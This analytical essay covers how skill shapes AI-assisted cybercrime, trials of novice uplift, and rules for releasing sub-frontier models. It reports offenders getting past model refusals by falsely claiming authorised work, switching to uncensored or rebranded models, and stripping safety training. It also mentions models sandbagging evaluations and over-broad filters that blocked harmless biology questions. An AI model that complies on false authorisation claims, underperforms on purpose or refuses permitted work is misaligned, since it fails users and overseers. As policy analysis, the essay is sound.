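In August 2026, security researchers at Cisco Talos compared offenders of different abilities, using chat logs and coding sessions that the offenders had accidentally exposed. They concluded that existing skill largely determines what people achieve with AI. Beginners produced malicious programs that technically worked, but they couldn't improve or repair them. Experts built highly effective attack platforms or found a series of new flaws to sell or report.

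One of the beginners wanted to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. He didn't understand the program the AI model had written for him. After delivering a basic version, the model began treating his requests as suspicious and refusing to fix the program's faults. A competent programmer could have fixed them without the model, but this beginner had to argue with it over each repair.

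Another offender was experienced in bulk email but not in programming. He used AI to build a system that sent messages to millions of old addresses to see which still worked. He knew enough about email to notice when the reported results were implausible, and had the AI investigate. He spent much of the sessions fixing the AI's mistakes, and he never fixed a fault that made Gmail limit his messages. Still, Talos thought AI had greatly extended what he could do. His case fits the argument that a model helps most when it removes someone's last obstacle.

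Skilled offenders use the same commercial products as beginners. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an operator who used Claude Code to help scan millions of systems and confirmed more than 900 break-ins. The operator then sorted the results, checked the stolen data and concentrated on particular victims, whereas the attacker Amazon described moved on to the next easy target. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well but still relied heavily on Claude to write the code.

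Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) says that the hackers Talos studied mostly used closed models. Those models could refuse, but they often complied when a hacker simply claimed to be doing authorised work. One offender switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task without objection.

Criminal forums also advertise AI tools made for crime. Some, including later versions of WormGPT, have turned out to be ordinary models with a new name and new instructions. These products may refuse less often and be easier to find, but they are no more capable than the models they run on. Counting each one as a new criminal AI would exaggerate how much has changed.

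The number of attackers can grow even if AI helps experts more than novices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the yearly victims of 100 skilled criminals from 10 each to 20, and that 1,000 people who previously had no victims each now have one every two years. The skilled criminals account for 1,000 of the extra victims each year and the newcomers for 500. The experts gained far more per person, but the number of active offenders in a year rose from 100 to at least 600, if each of the newcomers' 500 victims has a different attacker.

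### Comparing novices and experts in a trial

In a controlled trial, researchers don't have to guess an offender's skill from the evidence left behind. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND asked 157 people to carry out practice attacks on deliberately vulnerable systems. Half could use leading chatbots of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI.

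| Measure | Novices | People with technical backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in completion of the easiest attack with AI | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed with AI, among those who finished a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Completion of the harder attacks | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

The estimates for completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in speed. The trial was too small to support strong conclusions about novices. If 20% of them could complete an attack without AI and 38% with it, researchers would need about 100 novices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more people than took part in the whole trial.

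AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", and think AI gave them some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. This supports the idea that AI brings in people who would otherwise give up, though these volunteers had already agreed to try. The AI refused half of the people who had it at least once, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times.

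Data from a hacking contest suggest the opposite. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports a comparison by the training company Hack The Box of 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Experienced teams became much more productive with agents, but less skilled teams did worse. Teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so the weaker teams that used them may already have differed from the weaker teams that did not. The RAND result is also hard to interpret, because technical participants who could already manage the easiest attack had less room to improve. The two studies therefore do not settle whether skilled or unskilled people gain more.

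RAND's result was soon outdated. By April 2026, Sperisen and colleagues had retested the same challenges using Claude Code with two newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in mainly when a process froze. People using the chatbots of August 2025 had spent up to eight hours on the harder challenges and almost always failed.

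Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were available to the public, and Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview was more capable at hacking. The retest is therefore direct evidence that a sub-frontier model can do work that novices used to fail at, provided they can install it. But Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were also more capable than the 2025 models, so the retest doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the simpler way of working. Giving novices the same model as a chatbot and as an agent would separate the two effects.

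The retest also included no novices. The researchers ran the agent themselves, on systems that nobody was defending, and in at least one case it saved time by building on what another AI model had already done to the target. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) had a useful design for the missing comparison. Human contestants used an AI assistant during a 24-hour competition, and agents attempted the same challenges alone. If agents alone did as well as experts with assistants, the user's skill would hardly matter for those tasks. Researchers would still need to recruit beginners. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) surveyed people who had tried a security competition's challenges, and only about a fifth called themselves beginners.

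### Why case reports cannot give a rate

The number of published cases has grown quickly. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of attacks in which someone reported or credibly suspected the use of AI, includes 27 cases from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026 up to November 17. The share of cases in which AI reportedly carried out attack work itself rose from 16% in 2025 to 45% in 2026. The list warns that it counts what people noticed and wrote up, "which is not the same as what happened".

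Much of the rise could come from existing criminals adopting AI, or from investigators looking harder for its use. The evidence is also uneven. Only 146 of the 289 cases since 2023 count as confirmed, and just 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers.

Like arrest records, published cases may make beginners look more common than they are. Amazon, OALABS, SOCRadar and Talos all learned about offenders from files the offenders had failed to protect. Suppose 10% of unskilled offenders make this mistake but only 1% of skilled ones do. If there are 100 unskilled offenders and 900 skilled ones, investigators will find 10 unskilled offenders and 9 skilled ones. More than half of the published cases will involve unskilled people, even though they are only a tenth of the offenders. But beginners who fail completely leave no victim and may never appear in a report.

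AI companies' evidence is limited in a different way. Anthropic can study misuse of Claude in detail, but it can't see what the same person does with a rival's chatbot or a downloaded model. Anthropic says its cases probably reflect patterns across all frontier models, which is plausible, but it can't check this from its own logs. Reports from AI companies will also tend to miss the people who rely most on open-weight models. Security companies have a commercial reason to publicise alarming cases, although the details they publish often suggest that the offenders were incompetent.

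### Figures that could answer the question

To find out whether the number of attackers has grown, researchers would need to count offenders or attacks in the same way before and after the tools became available.

| Figure | How to collect it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders' skill over time | Experts grade old and new cases by what the person did when tools failed | Logs that show this are rare in older cases |
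| Attacks before and after a release | Decoy servers record attempts of several kinds | Existing criminals adopt new tools too |
| People with no earlier record | AI companies, police and security firms compare banned users with known offenders | Stolen accounts, and past crimes that nobody detected |

For the second figure, researchers could compare attacks that agents make much easier with attacks where agents help little. If the first kind rose from 1,000 to 1,800 a month after a release while the second rose from 1,000 to 1,200, the release might explain 600 of the 800 extra attacks of the first kind, assuming both kinds would otherwise have grown equally. This comparison would not show who carried out the attacks, so researchers would still need the third figure to separate newcomers from professionals with better tools.

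No published figure does this yet. The cases do show that people with little skill have used cheap or stolen access to AI to break into dozens of organisations, and sometimes hundreds of systems. They probably could not have attacked on that scale without it. They mostly succeeded where someone had left a weak password or an old flaw in place, and several gave themselves away. None of the beginners described here is known to have made much money, but BabidiGhost has already stolen the data of the insurer's customers.

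## How release rules treat models below the frontier

The models that solved all of RAND's hacking challenges in April 2026 were not the most capable at the time, so it matters how thoroughly developers test such models before release. One argument for testing them less is that if people have used a stronger model for months without disaster, a weaker one should be safe too. The developer can then save its best testers for the next frontier model. Full testing is also slow and expensive, as the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed.

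The argument works when two models differ only in ability. It is less convincing when the weaker model also accepts live video, costs a tenth as much or has downloadable weights, since any of these could help people who would have failed with the stronger model.

### Three kinds of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum divides developers' tests for dangerous abilities into three kinds.

| Assessment | What the developer does | Reassuring result |
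|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Runs benchmarks on the new model and on one it has already assessed | The new model scores below a model that was safe without safeguards, or about the same as one whose safeguards it will share |
| Bottleneck | Tests a skill that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory troubleshooting | The model does not supply the skill |
| Threat simulation | Has people or the model act out much of an attack, using harmless substitutes | The model makes little difference to success |

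The Virology Capabilities Test is useful for a bottleneck assessment, and the trial by Hong and colleagues is close to a threat simulation. For sub-frontier models, the Forum thinks comparing benchmark scores is usually enough. It doubts that developers can run threat simulations on every model and suggests running them occasionally to estimate the risk from AI models in general.

Comparing models requires accurate scores, and a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability, as it did for gpt-oss. The Forum advises developers to check for refusals, for test questions that leaked into the training data, and for models that underperform on purpose. It also warns that comparisons become less reliable as models approach a dangerous level of capability, because a small gain on a benchmark may then reflect a large gain in practice.

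Only the first of the two reassuring results in the first row can justify publishing weights, because filters and monitoring don't come with the downloaded copies. The company therefore has to show that the older model would have been safe without any safeguards.

### When a lower score is not enough

The Forum makes an exception for new modalities that might help with biological laboratory work. These "could warrant thorough assessment" even if the model scores below the frontier on general benchmarks. A model that can interpret video of a novice's lab work may get the same score on typed questions as one that can't, so comparing their scores would not reveal this important difference.

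The exception is sensible, but the word "could" leaves the decision to each company. The Forum's report is about severe threats to public safety, so the exception doesn't cover a photo editor that makes fake nudes of classmates or a program that clones voices.

The Forum also mentions changes that might not need extra testing, such as basic computer use, provided they don't meaningfully expand what an attacker could already do. That looked reasonable in 2025. Since then, agents that run commands for their users have let people with little skill break into dozens of organisations, although this is partly because models have improved. A developer applying the Forum's condition today would probably have to test a cheap model that had just gained the ability to act as an agent.

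Developers can go beyond a quick benchmark without running an eight-week trial by testing the change itself. For example, they could check whether photographs improve a model's advice on failed experiments. If the photographs made no difference, the lower benchmark score would be much better evidence of safety.

### Which models count under EU law

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with *systemic risk*. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* say the core of the definition is that the risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure in advance, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

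Small models are usually far below this threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of text. If a company trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the total would be:

6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴

This is about a ninth of the threshold, and the company would need to train on about 139 trillion tokens to reach it. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that models trained with more than 10²³ calculations have lighter duties, which cover transparency and copyright. The Commission can also designate a model below the higher threshold, but only if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The Act's criteria for this include the model's modalities and number of users.

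The *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Companies may comply with the Act in other ways, but CSET points out that regulators will presume that companies following the Code comply, which is a strong reason to sign it.

The Code takes a much broader view of where risk comes from than the Act's definition suggests. Its list of risk sources includes:

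- the ability to process several modalities, such as images, audio and video
- how the company releases and distributes the model
- how easily someone can remove its guardrails
- how many businesses and individuals use it
- how many people might misuse it, and how capable and motivated they are.

A company that follows the Code has to consider all of these features, but only for a model that already counts as having systemic risk, and models usually qualify by being very capable. A weak model that millions of people can run at home may have most of these features and still not be covered.

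The Code lists child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among the risks that companies should consider when looking for systemic ones. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, and the surge of sexualised images made with Grok did not require an unusually good image editor. European regulators have had to rely on other rules for such cases, including the Digital Services Act and the new ban on tools for making fake nudes.

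The chairs wanted to keep the scope narrow. They drafted the chapter on the assumption that it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to consider updating the threshold, to let companies contest the presumption, and to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. This would spare small developers a great deal of work. It would also tie the duties to a model's capability rather than to how easily people can get it, and leave other laws to deal with risks that come mainly from easy access.

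### The "similarly safe or safer" test

A company can reduce its duties under the Code by comparing a new model with a *safe reference model*. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The company must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. A company that built the reference model is assumed to know enough. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

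The new model counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions:

1. The company does not reasonably foresee a materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks of both general ability and the dangerous ability in question. The company may disregard negligible differences, and small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
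3. No known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The company makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model may qualify on hacking risk but not on biological weapons risk. The company must also leave a safety margin wide enough for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference.

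When a lower-scoring model qualifies, the company still has to assess the risk itself, though it doesn't have to repeat earlier work that remains valid. But it can avoid most outside scrutiny, because it no longer has to bring in independent evaluators before release or give outside researchers free access afterwards, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report.

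(A separate exemption depends on ability alone. A company need not follow the Code's rules on protecting a model from theft if a more capable one is already available for download. This is reasonable, because a thief could simply download the better model.)

### A weaker model with video and open weights

Suppose a company has fully assessed its hosted model, which accepts text and photographs, and found the risk acceptable. It then builds a smaller model that scores lower on both a general benchmark (62% versus 70%) and a biology benchmark (44% versus 50%). But the smaller model also accepts live video, and the company plans to publish its weights.

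| Condition | Biological weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No materially different route to harm | Probably fails, because the model could supervise a novice at the bench | Uncertain, because attackers could now run the model unmonitored |
| 2. Scores no higher | Passes on typed questions, but needs a test with video | Passes if its hacking scores are also lower |
| 3. No known difference that materially raises risk | Fails unless the company can show that neither video nor the loss of safeguards matters | Passes only if the hosted model was safe without its safeguards |

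A company that looked only at the scores would stop at the second condition and conclude that its model was safer. For biology, even that conclusion would be premature, because the Code requires tests in the modalities relevant to the risk.

The third condition depends on why the hosted model was safe. If it contained too little information to help an attacker even without refusals or monitoring, publishing a model that contains less may add little risk. If it was safe because filters stopped dangerous requests, comparing the two models does not show that publishing is safe, because those filters will not protect the downloaded copies.

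The new model would probably not qualify on biological weapons risk, but it might on hacking risk. The company makes this judgement itself and must justify it to the EU's AI Office, but the public may never see the justification. If the hosted model later loses its status as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another or to complete the work it skipped. This is a useful correction if the new model is also hosted, but it comes too late if the new model's weights have already been released.

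### What companies do with smaller models

Public documents make it hard to tell how often companies test smaller models less. The Forum describes comparison as common practice among developers, but doesn't identify the models that were assessed only by comparison. The Code doesn't require companies to publish summaries for the models most likely to have had reduced testing.

OpenAI said it concentrated its worst-case tests of gpt-oss on the larger model because that model was more capable. This is a sound way to find the worst thing either model can do, but it doesn't show which of the two will lead to more misuse. Thinking Machines, by contrast, tested both sizes of Inkling.

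Company policies don't make the decision easy to predict. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. They based their criteria partly on practice in aviation and nuclear power, so low scores are not surprising in such a young industry. Most of the frameworks scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions. A company that tests only for a fixed list of dangers could easily overlook a new one that comes with video or speech.

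Anthropic has extended some restrictions to models below its most capable one. According to its October announcement, the safeguards that block most security work also cover Sonnet 5.5, which ranks below Opus and Fable. This is a change from earlier in the year, when Opus 4.6, one of the two models that solved RAND's challenges, had no safeguards that blocked hacking requests, according to Anthropic's post on Fable 5.

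Anthropic also uses weaker models as a safety measure. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its filters passed requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to the less capable Opus 4.8. This assumes that the weaker model can't give dangerous help, or that its own safeguards will stop it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fallback was Opus 5 by August. The fallback therefore becomes more capable over time, and Anthropic has to keep checking that it is still weak enough.

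### One model under two sets of rules

The risk a model poses can depend heavily on access, as with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, but organisations must apply to use Mythos for security work or biomedical research.

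A test of the underlying model's ability would give the same result for both versions, so it couldn't show which was riskier to offer to the public. The versions differ in their filters and in who may use them. The EU's Code also treats restricting access as a safety measure, such as by limiting use to vetted users or initially withholding a model's weights.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out how the three tiers of access for security work differ.

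| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins and confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
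| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government. Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, are banned in every tier.

Criminals who can't pass the checks for verified access may try to steal an account from someone who has. The man who broke into at least 14 companies in 2026 was already running some stolen copies of Claude Code. Anthropic requires people in the programme to use multi-factor authentication and to replace, at least every seven days, the keys that connect their software to Claude, so a stolen key soon stops working. From December 15, 2026, it will ban long-lived keys.

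OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. AppSec Santa (2026), a website about software security, reports that on April 30 OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders. Anthropic also runs a verification programme for life scientists.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a tiered access system for all AI, run by regulators or a standards body. Anyone could use and download simple models for learning. Researchers and businesses could register to get stronger ones, with tighter checks as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use models at or near the frontier, and nobody could download those. Regulators would judge each model's capability, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences could be in its field, and its purpose and safety record. Each model would go in the highest tier indicated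 by any of these factors.

A model with modest benchmark scores could therefore face strict controls if it acted for long periods without supervision. It might also move up a tier if people could easily remove its safeguards. But neither modality nor the number of users is a criterion by itself, so adding live video or putting the model in a popular app might not change its tier.

Toh and Jain argue, in part, that testing a model reveals little about the altered copies people make from its weights, since removing safety training may cost only a few hundred dollars. This is true if the developer tests only the finished product, but a developer who tests a copy without refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, learns much more about what others could do with the weights. Enforcement is the harder problem for their proposal, because a developer in one country can publish weights that people everywhere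 download.

### Pre-release access in the United States

Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order also directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. Developers can then ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for the scheme.

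The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. But a government that wanted compulsory reviews would need a way to tell when a model had become dangerous. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the benchmark could provide one.

Within weeks the government was influencing who could use new models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and restored it on July 1. OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that it would release GPT-5.6 first to a few government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

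Critics with different politics concluded that the scheme was voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto licensing or advance-approval system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected less to the power to block a release than to its arbitrary use after the fact, and noted that Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The article suggested that the government's long dispute with Anthropic was the real motive, but offered no direct evidence.

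The government reportedly completed the detailed rules in early August but did not publish them, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the rules covered or who had seen the rules.

It is therefore unclear how the scheme treats a weaker model. If qualification depends mainly on the hacking benchmark, a model that was poor at hacking but good at guiding laboratory work through a camera would not qualify, and neither would a cheap voice-cloning model. Such a benchmark could be a good way to choose models for a review of cyber risk, but not to decide which models need any review at all.

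### Costs to researchers and small developers

Filters that stop a few dangerous requests can block many harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people ask biology questions and 100 of them mean harm. A filter that stops 95 of those 100 and blocks 2% of everyone else would block about 20,000 harmless users. Only about one in 211 blocked people would mean harm. Identity checks can reduce the number of harmless users blocked, because a company can relax the filter for people it has good reason to trust.

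Biologists ran into this problem when Fable 5 came out. Anthropic rerouted most biology and chemistry questions so that it could release the model sooner, and admitted that the filters were too broad. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers. Even after Anthropic relaxed the filters, one user joked that Fable still refused to answer basic biology questions.

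In August Anthropic rewrote the rules its filters follow, which cut rerouted biology requests by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now get through far more often, but Constantin reports that the filters still block virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or for weapons. For example, developing a live vaccine can involve growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

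Anthropic defends its filters by saying its tests found that Fable 5 could give someone trying to make a biological weapon significant help that they could not find anywhere else. If that is right, the filters prevent harm that no other existing tool would make possible, and even people who care only about marginal risk should accept some of the filters' drawbacks. The finding doesn't justify blocking harmless questions, and Anthropic has kept reducing those blocks. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before, but a fall in blocked requests can't confirm this, since it doesn't show whether the filters still catch the dangerous ones.

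Security researchers face more paperwork. An individual needs a paid account and a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and can get only the lowest of the three tiers. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof must have been in business for at least a year and have two certified testers. Start-ups can't yet use the programme for products that let customers prompt the model directly. Anthropic keeps participants' data by default to look for misuse, which is awkward for firms with confidential clients.

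Some of these drawbacks are modest. People don't need the programme for everyday tasks such as reviewing code or fixing known flaws, and an applicant who is turned down can try again after seven days. AppSec Santa describes a researcher whose work Claude blocked in the morning and who had approval by the afternoon, though that is one person's experience with an earlier version of the programme. Anthropic has also widened access. It gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in April and was adding about 150 more organisations by June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* reports that open-source projects can apply for money to fix flaws.

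Researchers, including child-safety experts, may turn to a weaker open-weight model if they can't get access to a stronger one. This keeps their work going, but strict rules on strong models can therefore increase demand for models with fewer safeguards.

Small developers have a different complaint, which is that they may have to follow rules written with much larger companies in mind. The EU's Code makes some allowance for this by letting small and medium-sized companies put less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside testing. In the United States, small developers may not know what the rules are. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government showed its framework mainly to large companies and largely left out open-source developers. Many small developers' models may be too weak for the framework to cover, but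 the developers can't be sure until the government publishes it.
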